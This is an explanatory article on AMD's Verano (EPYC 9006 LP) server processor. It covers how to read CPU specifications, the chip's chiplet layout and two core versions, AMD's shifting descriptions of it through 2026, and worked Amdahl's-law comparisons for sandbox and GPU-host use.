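# AMD's Verano server processor (EPYC 9006 LP)

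## What Verano is and how to read a server processor's specification

Verano is a server processor from AMD, the American company that designs both processors and GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI models. Its product name is EPYC 9006 LP. EPYC is AMD's server processor brand, and the 9006 series is its sixth generation, whose main line is code-named Venice. Verano is the first EPYC to use LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory. It also has a narrower purpose than Venice. AMD (2026) calls it "purpose-built as an AI host node CPU", meaning that it sits beside GPUs and keeps them supplied with data.

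Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, showed Verano on 12 October 2026 at the OCP Global Summit in San Jose, and it should go on sale in the second half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Процессоры EPYC Verano 9006 LP для суперчипов AMD выйдут в следующем году* (2026). *AMD EPYC 9006 Venice Unveiled* (Chiappetta, 2026) lists the months-long wait for it among the drawbacks of the 9006 family. Nobody outside AMD has tested the chip, so for now readers can judge it only by its specification, and several of the quantities in a processor's specification are easy to misread.

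### Cores, threads, clock speed and power

A core is the part of a processor that carries out a program's instructions. Each core can work on a different program, which suits a data centre, where thousands of unrelated requests arrive at once. The largest fifth-generation EPYC has 192 cores and the largest Venice has 256. AMD makes its current core in two versions. Zen 6 reaches higher clock speeds, and Zen 6C is smaller, so more cores fit in one processor.

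A thread is one stream of instructions. AMD's server cores can each run two at a time, a technique called simultaneous multithreading, so a 256-core Venice offers 512 threads. As Wong and Patel explain in *CPUs are Back* (2026), the two threads share most of the core's hardware, so the second mostly runs while the first waits for data. Running two threads falls well short of doubling a core's performance. Cloud companies rushed to switch the feature off after researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown security flaws in 2018, and *CPUs are Back* puts the performance loss at up to 30%, which implies that the second thread had been adding at most about 43%.

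This matters for "agents per watt", one of AMD's favourite measures, which is really threads per watt. An AI agent is a program in which a model plans a task and carries it out in steps, using other software. AMD states in the endnotes to its July 2026 slides that it estimated the number of agents from the number of threads, under a theoretical workload.

Clock speed is the number of steps, or cycles, a core completes each second. A core running at 5 gigahertz (GHz) completes five billion. The amount of work a core does in each cycle depends on its design, so clock speed is a fair comparison only between cores of the same type. The speed on a specification sheet is usually the boost frequency, which is the highest a core can reach when power and temperature allow. Cores generally run slower when all of them are busy.

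Power sets that limit. AMD began stating a "Default CPU Power" with the 9006 series, which covers the core dies and the input/output dies together at a given level of performance. It replaces the older term TDP (thermal design power). Processors with the same number of cores can have quite different power figures. AMD lists one 256-core Venice model, the EPYC 9996, at 600 watts and another, the EPYC 9956, at 400 watts. AMD used the 600-watt model for its estimates of top performance and the 400-watt model for agents per watt. Both have 512 threads, so using the 400-watt model raises the score from 0.85 to 1.28 threads per watt without any agent running faster.

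### Cache and chiplets

A core that needs data from the memory modules typically has to wait about 100 nanoseconds, which is 500 ticks at 5 GHz. Processors therefore carry cache, a small, fast store on the silicon for data that the cores have used recently or will probably need soon. The first two levels of cache belong to individual cores. The third, L3, is much larger, and a group of neighbouring cores shares it. Specifications usually quote the size of the L3.

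AMD builds its large processors from several pieces of silicon, called chiplets or dies, joined in a single package. The chiplets that hold the cores and their cache are called core complex dies, or CCDs. An input/output (I/O) die connects the cores to memory, GPUs and other devices.

Part of the reason is that small dies reduce waste. Flaws fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, and one flaw can spoil a whole die. The other part is that separate dies can use different manufacturing processes. Cores gain a lot from the newest process, which is also the most expensive. The circuits that drive signals out to memory modules and other devices shrink much less from one process to the next, so AMD can leave them on an older, cheaper one. AMD's slides for Venice list two processes, 2 nanometres and 6 nanometres, without matching them to particular dies. In earlier generations AMD put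 the cores on the newer process, so Venice probably does too.

Chiplets also let AMD make many products from a few parts. xpu.pub's *AMD Epyc 9006 package and die* (2026) includes the EPYC 9176F as an example. A Zen 6 chiplet holds 12 cores and 48 megabytes (MB) of L3 cache, or 4 MB per core. The 9176F has only 16 cores but 192 MB of L3, or 12 MB per core, which implies four chiplets, each with four working cores and all of its cache. AMD plans to reach the same ratio in the 9006X models by stacking extra cache dies with the core chiplets. The largest will have 96 cores and 1,152 MB. Readers therefore can't work out the number of chiplets in a package from the number of working cores, or the reverse.

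Dividing the cores into groups slows communication between some of them, but every large processor has this problem because wiring every pair of cores directly soon becomes impractical. Wong and Patel count one connection for two cores, six for four and 28 for eight. The general formula is n(n − 1)/2 for n cores, so 256 cores would need 32,640. Designers instead let cores share routes, which means some data has to travel further. Wong and Patel report that on Intel server chips from about a decade ago, which had two rings of cores, delays were under 50 nanoseconds within a ring and over 100 nanoseconds between rings. AMD's chiplets have a similar problem, since data moving between core chiplets has to leave one piece of silicon and enter another.

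### Memory channels and bandwidth

A memory channel is an independent path between the processor and its memory. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that all the channels together can carry each second, follows from three numbers:

**bandwidth = number of channels × width in bytes × transfers per second**

Take a single channel of DDR5, the standard server memory. It is 64 bits wide, which is 8 bytes. At 8,000 megatransfers per second (MT/s), a speed that Venice supports, it moves 8 bytes eight billion times a second:

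1 × 8 bytes × 8,000 million per second = 64,000 million bytes per second = 64 GB/s

AMD does the same calculation in its endnotes for Intel's competing Xeon 6980P. 12 channels × 8 bytes × 8,800 MT/s gives 844,800 megabytes per second, or about 0.8 terabytes per second (TB/s).

People usually quote a processor's number of memory channels and transfer rate but leave out the channel width. Those two figures are enough to compare the bandwidth of two DDR5 processors, because their channels are all 8 bytes wide. LPDDR5X channels are narrower, so a processor that uses them can have more channels than a DDR5 processor and still have less bandwidth.

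The result is the maximum bandwidth. Real programs get less because memory needs time to refresh and to switch between reading and writing. Bandwidth is separate from capacity, the amount of data the memory holds, which depends on the modules.

### Three jobs for a CPU in an AI data centre

A processor of this kind is usually called a CPU (central processing unit) when GPUs are also present. GPUs do most of the arithmetic in AI because they have thousands of units that work in parallel; Wong and Patel put CPUs 100 to 1,000 times behind on such work. AMD still expects the data centre CPU market to grow from about $26 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2030. The forecast comes from a company that sells CPUs, but its breakdown of the demand is useful. In the July slides, AMD sorts its processors by three jobs.

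**The host CPU**, which AMD calls a host node CPU and others call a head node CPU, sits in the same server as the GPUs. It prepares data, hands out work and moves results, and expensive GPUs sit idle when they have to wait for it. Wong and Patel write that one host CPU usually serves two or four GPUs, and that it needs fast individual cores, large caches and high bandwidth to both memory and devices.

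AMD's endnotes describe a test that shows how a host can slow a GPU down. AMD ran a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on one Nvidia B200 GPU and kept part of the model in the host's memory, so that the GPU had to fetch that part over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and other devices. The system produced 148.4 tokens (word fragments) a second with 6 GB of the model in host memory, and 61.7 with 20 GB there. The link was the bottleneck, because it ran at 89 to 95% of its limit while the host's memory delivered less than 10% of its maximum of 614 GB/s. AMD projects that PCIe 6.0, which is twice as fast, would raise output by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9, but it had not measured this.

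The test is an extreme case. The model takes up about 61 GB and would have fitted in the GPU's own memory. The test also used only one GPU. Four GPUs, each on a PCIe 6.0 link that carries 128 GB/s in each direction, could together draw 512 GB/s, and at that point the host's memory bandwidth also starts to matter.

**The agent sandbox server** runs the code and tools that AI agents use. A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps faulty or malicious programs from damaging anything outside it. AMD (2026) points out in a white paper on the 9006 series that a single request to an agent can set off several tool calls, database queries and runs of newly written code. Most of this is ordinary software that runs on CPUs. Training creates similar demand, because a model learning to program needs somewhere to compile and check its attempts. Wong and Patel report that at one of the sites Microsoft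 built for OpenAI, a 48-megawatt building of CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster. According to AMD's slides, sandboxes need as many capable cores per watt as possible. The speed of each core matters less than it does in a host.

**The general-purpose server** runs websites, databases, storage and business applications, as servers did before the AI boom. In its slides, AMD calls for a balance of performance, core count, power and cost for this job. Existing software matters a lot here because most data centre programs run on x86, the instruction set that AMD and Intel processors share. AMD argues in the white paper that moving to another instruction set requires new builds, new tests and sometimes new code. AMD has an obvious interest in that argument, but the work is real for a company with many old programs.

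AMD does not assign most of its chips to a single job. The 256-core Venice is for sandboxes, but AMD also offers high-frequency versions of Venice as host CPUs and recommends the smaller models, with 8 to 128 cores, for both business software and sandboxes. It lists Verano only for the host node. It is therefore reasonable to judge Verano by how well it feeds GPUs, and a little unfair to mark it down for having fewer cores than the largest Venice.

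### The Open Compute Project and reference designs

Su showed Verano at a summit of the Open Compute Project (OCP), which Meta founded and which promotes standardised server specifications. Martin (2026), in *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements*, cites a report that a record 15,000 people attended the 2026 meeting. OCP members publish designs for others to build on. In October 2025, for instance, Meta introduced a specification at OCP for a double-width open rack with the power and cooling that AI systems need, and AMD (2025) announced that it had built Helios, its own rack of GPUs, on that specification.

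Helios is a reference design, a detailed plan for a complete rack that other companies can copy or change. AMD says it is intended for server manufacturers and hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies). ABI Research describes a version that AMD validated with Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment. This version supports racks of 246 kilowatts, and its documents extend beyond the rack to cover power distribution, cooling, floor layouts, and simulations of heat and electrical load.

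AMD announced a second rack design, Helion, on the day Su showed Verano, and calls it an "open blueprint" for AI agents. The core counts and power figures that AMD publishes for such a rack describe its own design. Manufacturers that adopt the design may fit different processors or fewer of them, so the racks customers buy can differ from AMD's figures.

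## How Verano differs from Venice, and how its description changed

AMD divides the EPYC 9006 series into four families. The 9006 SP7 and 9006 SP8 make up the main line, Venice, and are named after their sockets, the mounts that connect a processor to its circuit board. The 9006X SP7 is Venice-X, a version with extra cache, and the 9006 LP is Verano. Each family will contain several models, according to AMD (2026).

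In its July 2026 keynote slides, AMD includes Verano in the "Venice" portfolio, so "Venice" sometimes means the whole series. In the launch announcement, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026), AMD calls "Verano" a former code name, but it was still using the name on slides in November.

The table below also has a row for the high-frequency Venice models on SP7. AMD doesn't count them as a separate family, but they do the same job as Verano and are the most similar to it.

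| Line | Maximum cores | Memory | Intended job | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice on SP7 | 256 | 16 channels of DDR5 | Agent sandboxes, general-purpose servers | Launched July 2026 |
| High-frequency Venice on SP7 | 96 | 16 channels of DDR5 | Host CPU in GPU servers | Launched July 2026 |
| Venice on SP8 | 128 | 8 channels of DDR5 | Business servers, smaller sandboxes | First half of 2027 |
| Venice-X (9006X) on SP7 | 96 | 16 channels of DDR5 | Simulation and other technical computing | Second half of 2027 |
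| Verano (9006 LP) | 72 (Zen 6) or 192 (Zen 6C) | 24 channels of LPDDR5X | Host CPU in rack-scale GPU systems | Second half of 2027 |

Most of the Venice figures come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*, which lists the individual models. Verano's two core counts come from TecStudio's *AMD EPYC Verano terá até 192 núcleos e memória LPDDR5X* (2026), a Brazilian report on AMD slides that the hardware news site Wccftech published in November.

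Venice on SP8 has half the memory channels of Venice on SP7, but each channel takes two modules, so a smaller server can still hold a lot of memory. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *AMD EPYC Verano "Highest Frequency" & Venice-X "3D V-Cache" CPUs Launch* that Microsoft will offer Venice-X in its Azure cloud in 2027.

### What makes Verano a separate line

Verano uses Zen 6 or Zen 6C cores, as Venice does, so the cores don't explain the difference between them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both with its 2-nanometre technology. Venice also offers the same choice between fast cores and dense ones. Among its 96-core SP7 models, the EPYC 9686F runs at up to 5 GHz and the EPYC 9656 at up to 3.7 GHz.

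Clock speed doesn't distinguish Verano from Venice either. In July AMD listed a maximum of 5 GHz for both Verano and the high-frequency Venice. The November slides list 5.3 GHz for Verano's Zen 6 version, but TecStudio has reported the same speed for Venice-X, so the increase seems to apply to the Zen 6 core in general.

Verano differs from Venice mainly in how its cores connect to memory and to GPUs. Verano uses LPDDR5X memory on SOCAMM2 modules, which are small and replaceable. Every Venice uses DDR5, either on RDIMMs, the standard server modules, or in some cases on MRDIMMs, a faster version. AMD lists 112 Gb/s xGMI as Verano's link to GPUs and PCIe 6.0 as the high-frequency Venice's. xGMI is AMD's own connection between processors and between processors and GPUs. The memory and GPU connections both run through the I/O die, so AMD can change them and still use the core chiplets it designed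 for Venice.

These connections suit AI systems designed as whole racks. AMD argues that designers now plan them this way instead of server by server, and its roadmap assigns a processor to each year's GPU rack. In the July slides, AMD pairs Venice with Helios in 2026, Verano with Helios 500 in 2027, and a processor called Ferrara with Helios 600 in 2028. Ferrara belongs to the seventh EPYC generation, where AMD again lists the host CPU separately from the main line, so Verano looks like the start of a lasting branch of EPYC.

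Anyone who wants a host CPU now can buy the high-frequency Venice, which comes out about a year before Verano and is stronger on paper in several ways. It has 96 fast cores to Verano's 72, and its maximum memory bandwidth is 1.6 TB/s, twice the 0.8 TB/s that AMD gives for Verano.

The case for Verano has to depend on the GPU link and on power. In an infographic on the series, AMD promises "system power savings with LPDDR memory" but gives no figure. The saving could matter a lot in a rack at the limit of its power supply, because the GPUs can use every watt that the memory doesn't. Without a figure, though, nobody outside AMD can work out whether the saving makes up for the lost bandwidth.

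### 2025: a code name and a wrong guess

The Verano name became public in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AMD unwraps 2027 AI plans* reported that AMD's second rack-scale AI platform would arrive in 2027 with Verano processors, AMD Instinct MI500X data centre GPUs and Vulcano network cards. AMD again named Verano and the MI500 series for its 2027 rack in an account of its 2025 Financial Analyst Day.

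AMD has paired Verano with MI500 GPUs ever since, but has changed other parts of the plan. By July 2026 it had put Vulcano in the 2026 Helios and assigned two newer networking products, Como and Monza, to Helios 500.

AMD had disclosed little about the processor itself, and some outlets guessed at its core. TweakTown's *AMD confirms next-next-gen Zen 7-based EPYC 'Verano' CPUs* presented Verano's use of Zen 7, the successor to Zen 6, as confirmed by AMD. Wccftech was more careful in the body of its article, where it said it expected either an improved Zen 6 or Zen 7.

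Verano was easy to mistake for a new generation because EPYC generations have had their own code names, such as Turin for the fifth and Venice for the sixth. But AMD brings out a new rack every year and a new EPYC generation only every two years. The July 2026 roadmap puts Turin in 2024, Venice in 2026 and Florence, the first EPYC with Zen 7, in 2028. A rack for 2027 therefore had to use a processor from the generation already on sale, and AMD chose to make a new variant for it.

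In 2026, Wccftech's *AMD EPYC Verano CPUs Will Support LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 Memory* reported that Verano was initially thought to be a Zen 7 processor, but that AMD had since placed it in the sixth EPYC generation with Venice.

### May 2026: LPDDR, agents and the cloud

On 21 May 2026, AMD announced that TSMC had begun to increase production of Venice. In the summary at the top of the press release, AMD (2026) also called Verano "a follow on to 'Venice'" and linked its use of LPDDR to "growing memory demand in agentic AI workloads".

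Only that line in the release connects Verano with agents. In the paragraph about the chip, AMD described a processor for "cloud and AI computing workloads" and included LPDDR among the features meant to provide performance, bandwidth and efficiency where power is limited. Its stated aim was "performance-per-dollar-per-watt leadership". AMD gave no core count or release date, and did not yet describe Verano as a host for GPUs.

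The summary is also vague about what LPDDR does for agents, since "memory demand" could mean capacity or bandwidth. Verano's maximum bandwidth turned out to be half that of the fastest Venice. In the same line, AMD promises "industry leading integration of LPDDR", although Nvidia adopted LPDDR for servers first. The release is good evidence that AMD had chosen LPDDR and placed Verano in the sixth generation by May, but weak evidence that AMD designed the chip mainly to run agents.

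### July 2026: a host for GPU servers

Two months later, AMD described a much narrower role for Verano. It launched the 9006 series on 23 July at its Advancing AI 2026 event in San Francisco, where a keynote slide listed Verano only as a host node for GPU servers, alongside the high-frequency Venice.

Another slide gave Verano's main figures as 72 cores, 5 GHz and a 112 Gb/s connection between CPU and GPU. Mujtaba reproduced the slide under a heading that called Verano "purpose-built for agents", while AMD called it a host node CPU. The GPUs that Verano feeds may well run the models behind agents, so the two descriptions are easy to confuse, but under AMD's July plan the agents' code and tools would run on other processors.

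Tom's Hardware reported the same 72 cores in July, along with the 24 memory channels and the SOCAMM2 modules. It judged Verano the most direct competitor to Vera, Nvidia's server processor. AMD vice-president Ravi Kuppuswamy joked that the name could be read as "Vera-No".

The 72-core figure therefore predates the October reports that made it widely known. Shilov (2026) repeated it in *AMD's EPYC Verano AI host CPU will reportedly use a special SB1* on 8 October, four days before Lisa Su's keynote at the OCP Global Summit. The new detail reported in that article was the SB1 socket, since the July coverage had put Verano on SP8.

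### The OCP keynote of 12 October 2026

Su brought a physical Verano processor to the keynote, the first AMD had shown in public, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD 차세대 서버 CPU에 LPDDR5X…저전력 D램 수요 확대*, from the South Korean outlet inews24. The article includes photographs from AMD, with a caption that describes Su introducing a new CPU for AI servers.

Schroth (2026), in *AMD’s Helion Rack Packs 32,768 Zen 6 Cores*, remarks that AMD spent a whole keynote talking about racks of CPUs instead of GPUs.

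There is less evidence of what Su said about the chip. Wedelek (2026), in *AMD prezentuje procesory EPYC Verano dla AI*, includes the opening post from AMD's coverage of the keynote on X. In it, AMD says only that Su will explain how the company is building "the next era of AI infrastructure" and promises highlights in later posts. Neither Wedelek nor 박 quotes Su on Verano's cores, memory or release date.

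In coverage of the summit, Wedelek reported a new figure for Verano of up to 192 Zen 6 cores. 박 attributed the number to foreign media, pointed out that it didn't match the 72 cores AMD had given earlier, and sensibly advised readers to wait for confirmation. AMD showed a packaged processor at the event, but it is unclear from the reports whether Su gave the figure of 192 on stage.

### November 2026: why both core counts are right

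AMD's November slides resolved the conflict. Verano has up to six core chiplets, and AMD can use either of two types. A Zen 6 chiplet has 12 cores and a Zen 6C chiplet has 32:

6 × 12 = 72 cores

6 × 32 = 192 cores

With two threads per core, the fast Zen 6 version has 144 threads and the dense Zen 6C version has 384. The July slide gave the maximum for the Zen 6 version, and the October reports gave the maximum for the Zen 6C version. Wedelek's only mistake was calling all 192 cores Zen 6, when they are Zen 6C.

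Short summaries of Verano are easy to misread because the chip comes in two versions. TecStudio reports a maximum clock speed of 5.3 GHz for Zen 6 and 4.1 GHz for Zen 6C. A news item can correctly list "up to 192 cores" and "up to 5.3 GHz", but no Verano that AMD has described offers both. The version with the highest clock speed has 72 cores.

It isn't clear whether AMD had planned the 192-core version all along. AMD said in July that every 9006 family would include several models, and the May press release had described a chip for cloud computing, where a high core count is useful. Both are consistent with AMD having planned a dense version that it wasn't ready to discuss. But the July slide listed only 72 cores, and the 192-core figure surfaced around the time AMD announced Helion, a rack that needs as many cores as possible. The dense chiplet already existed for Venice, so AMD could have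 added the version fairly late.

The July description no longer covers the whole product, because by November AMD was also presenting Verano as a processor for server nodes such as Helion's. The 72-core version is still a close fit for the job of host CPU, while the 192-core version looks better suited to sandboxes.

### The release date

Verano is due in the second half of 2027. Tom's Hardware reported that date in July, and it matches AMD's November slides, one of which shows availability for all four 9006 families, ranging from "Available Now" to "2H '27".

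Other reports are less exact. Mujtaba wrote in July that Verano would launch "next year", and 박, Wedelek and TecStudio all say 2027. None of these reports gives a month or quarter, so they don't contradict the later date, though readers could take them to mean early 2027. The socket may have added to the confusion, because Venice on SP8 is due in the first half of 2027 and the July reports had put Verano on SP8 as well.

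Customers also have to wait after a processor launches before they can use it. AMD announced the increase in Venice production on 21 May 2026 and launched the chip on 23 July, but told customers to expect cloud services and manufacturers' servers from the fourth quarter, at least ten weeks after the launch. If Verano launches near the end of 2027 and follows the same pattern, the first systems will reach customers in 2028.

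AMD's recent record gives some reason to trust the schedule. In 2025 AMD expected its Helios rack in the third quarter of 2026, and it launched the rack in July 2026. But Helios 500 needs MI500 GPUs as well as Verano, so late GPUs would delay the rack even if Verano were ready. AMD has given a single date for the whole 9006 LP family, and TecStudio notes that it is still unclear which configurations will come first.

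## Cores and chiplets: two versions of one processor

Both versions of Verano, the fast one with Zen 6 cores and the dense one with Zen 6C cores, have the same layout, with two I/O dies and eight positions for core chiplets (CCDs). Six positions hold working chiplets. The other two hold what AMD calls "mechanical" chiplets, which do no computing, according to ServerNews and TecStudio.

In July it was still unclear whether Verano would have chiplets. xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026) pointed out that AMD could either design a new I/O die or put the cores and the I/O on a single die. Making two versions with single dies would have been expensive, because each would have needed its own 2-nanometre design.

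### The package

On one of the November slides, AMD lists TSMC's N2P process "for compute dies", meaning the core chiplets. N2P is an improved version of TSMC's first 2-nanometre process. ServerNews is probably simplifying when it writes that Verano as a whole uses N2P. Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores* reports that Venice's I/O dies stay on an older 6-nanometre process. AMD may well do the same in Verano, though neither ServerNews nor TecStudio gives a process for Verano's I/O dies.

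Besides the links to other devices, each I/O die contains an internal bus, circuits for power management and security, and accelerators. It also connects to two memory controllers, which ServerNews abbreviates as "MCD". If the D stands for "die", as it does in CCD, the four controllers are separate chiplets and the package has 12 working dies instead of eight. In that case, AMD could have switched to LPDDR5X without redesigning the whole I/O die.

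Two I/O dies have more edge space for connections than one, but when a core next to one die needs data from memory attached to the other, that data has to travel further to cross between them. An even split would give each I/O die three working chiplets, though ServerNews doesn't describe how AMD divides them.

### Mechanical chiplets

A mechanical chiplet is a piece of silicon, the same height as the working chiplets, that fills an otherwise empty position and supports the package. The cooler presses hard on the processor's metal lid, and the mechanical chiplets help spread that load. If two positions were empty, the lid would have less support there. The package could also bend more as it heats up, because silicon and the material underneath it expand at different rates. AMD used the same approach in 2017 in its first Threadripper desktop processors, which had two working dies and two blanks.

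Verano's "mechanical" chiplets may be blanks, or rejects with no electrical role, which is the more common meaning of the term. If so, no software update could turn a 192-core Verano into a 256-core one. ServerNews describes the chiplets as blocked and TecStudio describes them as deactivated, which could suggest that they are complete chiplets AMD has switched off and might switch on later.

Neither outlet reports any explanation from AMD for why Verano has six working chiplets when the largest Venice has eight. Six is not unusual for the 9006 series, though. AMD lists a 192-core Venice, the EPYC 9966, with 768 MB of L3 cache. A Zen 6C chiplet has 128 MB, so this is exactly the cache of six chiplets:

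768 ÷ 128 = 6

According to Tom's Hardware, the EPYC 9846 also has 768 MB of cache but only 168 cores. That fits six chiplets with 28 working cores each. AMD therefore seems to sell Venice models with six chiplets already, and the dense Verano has as many cores and as much cache as one of them.

Power and memory bandwidth are plausible reasons for stopping at six chiplets. Verano's platform allows up to 500 watts for compute, while the largest Venice uses 600. Verano's maximum memory bandwidth is 0.8 TB/s, half that of the fastest Venice. Shared equally, that is about 133 GB/s for each of six chiplets, but it would be only 100 GB/s for each of eight. Two more chiplets would have added cores that often had to wait for data or run slowly. AMD may also have wanted to save the expensive 2-nanometre silicon for Venice.

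### What Zen 6C gives up

The table gives the maximum for each version. AMD states the cache as 4 MB per core, and the totals follow by multiplication.

| | Zen 6 version | Zen 6C version |
|---|---|---|
| Working core chiplets | 6 | 6 |
| Cores per chiplet | 12 | 32 |
| Cores | 72 | 192 |
| Threads | 144 | 384 |
| Highest clock speed | 5.3 GHz | 4.1 GHz |
| L3 cache per chiplet | 48 MB | 128 MB |
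| Total L3 cache | 288 MB | 768 MB |

ServerNews prints the first version as "72T/144C", which swaps the threads and the cores.

Zen 6C's main drawback is its maximum clock speed, which is 23% lower than Zen 6's. Engineers can make a circuit faster by using larger transistors and leaving more space between parts of the design, or smaller by doing the opposite. The smaller core also uses less power, according to xpu.pub, and AMD fits 32 on a chiplet, compared with 12 Zen 6 cores.

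Both cores run the same programs, which isn't true of every pair of fast and compact cores. Even where it is, the compact core may do much less per cycle. Intel's Xeon 6+, for example, has up to 288 "efficiency" cores, which xpu.pub rates below Zen 6C in both clock speed and work per cycle. In earlier generations, AMD kept the logic of its full-size core and laid it out more tightly. ServerNews reports that Verano has the same instruction set as Venice and does the same work per cycle, but this compares whole processors, so it doesn't quite establish that Zen 6C does as much per cycle as Zen 6.

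Compact and full-size cores now each have 4 MB of L3 cache. In Turin, the previous generation, a compact core had 2 MB, half as much as a full-size core. Turin also needed 12 chiplets to reach 192 cores, according to Wccftech. The dense Verano reaches 192 cores with six working chiplets and has 768 MB of L3 cache, twice as much as the 192-core Turin.

The dense chiplet may have an advantage for programs whose threads share a lot of data. A program that keeps 32 cores busy fits on one Zen 6C chiplet. With Zen 6 it needs three chiplets, and more of its data has to pass through the I/O dies. If all 32 cores share the dense chiplet's cache, a single busy core can also use much more than its 4 MB share while the others are idle. However, larger caches usually take longer to search, which would cancel some of the benefit.

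### The "up to 27%" gain

AMD also claims that Zen 6 executes up to 27% more instructions per clock cycle (IPC). TecStudio notes that the slides Wccftech reproduced don't include the conditions of the comparison. The baseline for the figure is therefore unconfirmed.

The most likely baseline is Zen 5, because companies usually compare a new core with the one it replaces. An earlier estimate also supports this. In July, before AMD described Zen 6 more fully in November, xpu.pub estimated from AMD's first performance figures that Venice could have about 20% higher IPC than Turin. A typical gain of about 20% would be consistent with a best case of 27%.

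If the baseline is Zen 5, the fast Verano can do considerably more work than the Turin models that filled the same role. The largest 5 GHz Turin has 64 cores, which together run 320 billion cycles per second. The 72-core Verano runs 382 billion, or 19% more. The full 27% gain would raise the lead to about 51%, but ordinary programs would probably see less, because 27% is the best case.

Verano could also miss part of the gain, because IPC falls when a core has to wait for data from memory. xpu.pub expected about half of Venice's improvement to come from the core itself and the rest from better cache and memory. The fastest Venice has 2.7 times Turin's memory bandwidth, while Verano has about 1.3 times. ServerNews's statement that Verano has the same IPC as Venice is plausible for programs that stay mostly in cache, but less so for those that constantly read from memory.

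AMD has published another 27% figure that is easy to confuse with this one. Its *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* estimates that a 64-core Venice has 27% more performance per core than Nvidia's 88-core Vera. Performance per core here means the whole processor's performance divided by its number of cores, so clock speed, power and memory all affect it. For the 96-core Venice, the estimated lead drops to 11%.

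### Which version finishes first

A simple calculation shows how to choose between 72 fast cores and 192 slower ones. Suppose both types of core do the same work per cycle and every core runs at its maximum speed.

The dense version then has far more total capacity:

72 × 5.3 = 381.6 billion cycles per second

192 × 4.1 = 787.2 billion cycles per second

That is 2.06 times as much, but a program can use all of it only if it can split its work among all 192 cores. Most programs have some steps that must happen in order, such as reading the input, deciding how to divide the work and combining the results. One core does these steps while the others wait, and the fast version does them 29% faster (5.3 ÷ 4.1 = 1.29).

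Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, combines the two parts. Let *W* be the total work in billions of cycles, *s* the share that has to run on one core, *N* the number of cores and *f* the clock speed in GHz:

**time in seconds = W × [s ÷ f + (1 − s) ÷ (N × f)]**

The two versions take equally long when

s ÷ 5.3 + (1 − s) ÷ 381.6 = s ÷ 4.1 + (1 − s) ÷ 787.2

Moving the one-core terms to the right and the others to the left gives

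(1 − s) × (1 ÷ 381.6 − 1 ÷ 787.2) = s × (1 ÷ 4.1 − 1 ÷ 5.3)

(1 − s) × 0.00135 = s × 0.05522

s ÷ (1 − s) = 0.02445

s = 0.0239, or about 2.4%

So the 72-core version finishes first once more than about 2.4% of the work has to run on one core. For a job of 1,000 billion cycles, the times are:

| Share that has to run on one core | 72 Zen 6 cores | 192 Zen 6C cores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6 s | 1.3 s |
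| 1% | 4.5 s | 3.7 s |
| 2.4% | 7.1 s | 7.1 s |
| 5% | 11.9 s | 13.4 s |
| 10% | 21.2 s | 25.5 s |
| 100% | 188.7 s | 243.9 s |

The threshold is so low because one core is much slower than 72 working together. When the fast version does just 2.4% of the work on one core, that part takes 4.5 of the 7.1 seconds. Even a program that its developers consider highly parallel can easily exceed the threshold.

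The least realistic assumption is that all cores run at top speed. AMD lists the 192-core EPYC 9966 with a maximum of 4 GHz but a base clock, the speed AMD specifies for sustained work, of 2.9 GHz. xpu.pub gives the fast 96-core Venice, the EPYC 9686F, a base clock of 3.4 GHz. If these base clocks stand in for the speeds in the part of the job that uses all the cores, and the part that uses one core still runs at 5.3 and 4.1 GHz, the capacities fall to 245 and 557 billion cycles per second and the threshold rises to about 4%.

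Verano's base clocks could lower the threshold again. If each version has the full 500 watts for its cores, the fast 72-core version has 6.9 watts per core and the dense 192-core version has 2.6. The 96-core Venice has 5.2 watts per core, so the 72-core Verano could probably stay above 3.4 GHz. The EPYC 9966 has 3.1 watts per core, so the 192-core Verano might fall below 2.9 GHz. Nobody can say where the threshold is until AMD publishes the base clocks.

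The calculation also leaves out memory. All cores share the same 0.8 TB/s, or about 11 GB/s per core in the fast version and 4 GB/s in the dense one. The additional cores help very little when a program spends most of its time waiting for memory. Splitting a job into 192 pieces also takes more coordination than splitting it into 72, and the job isn't finished until the slowest piece is. Both effects favour the fast version. Running two threads per core would raise the output of both versions, by an amount that depends on the program.

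### Sandboxes and GPU hosts

Amdahl's law applies to a single job. A server for agent sandboxes usually runs many separate jobs, so the number of jobs matters more than how well each one splits across cores.

If 192 agents each start a task that takes 41 billion cycles and can use only one core, the dense version runs all the tasks at once and finishes in 10 seconds. A Zen 6 core needs only 7.7 seconds per task, but the fast version has to run the tasks in three rounds of 72, 72 and 48, which takes 23.2 seconds. The dense version is therefore the better sandbox server when it is busy. With 72 tasks or fewer, the fast version would return results sooner because no task has to wait for a core, and AMD describes many agent tasks as sensitive to delay.

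A GPU host, by contrast, has to keep its GPUs from sitting idle. AMD's *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* and *World’s Best Server CPU Portfolio for the Agentic Era* both recommend high-frequency processors for this job.

Suppose a group of GPUs computes for 90 milliseconds, then waits 10 milliseconds while one CPU core running at 4.1 GHz prepares the next batch. At 5.3 GHz, preparation takes 7.7 milliseconds, so each round lasts 97.7 milliseconds instead of 100 and the GPUs complete 2.3% more work. The gain is modest, but it applies to every GPU the host feeds, and GPUs cost much more than the processor. If well-written software prepares the next batch while the GPUs are still working on the current one, the faster core helps only when preparation takes longer than the GPUs' own work. A host with many separate streams of data to prepare might then do better with 192 cores.

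### How the dies exchange data

Data that moves between core chiplets, or between a core and memory, has to pass through an I/O die. ServerNews reports that AMD has improved this path in Verano for probe responses and heavy streams of writes.

A probe checks for the newest copy of some data. If one core has changed a value, the new version may exist only in the cache of that core's chiplet, while the memory still holds the old one. Before another core uses the value, the hardware sends a probe to the chiplets that might have a newer copy. If one of them does, its response includes the data. Probes could also matter for GPUs that read the host's memory through a link that keeps the caches consistent. Writes matter because a host constantly prepares data and stores it where the GPUs can fetch it.

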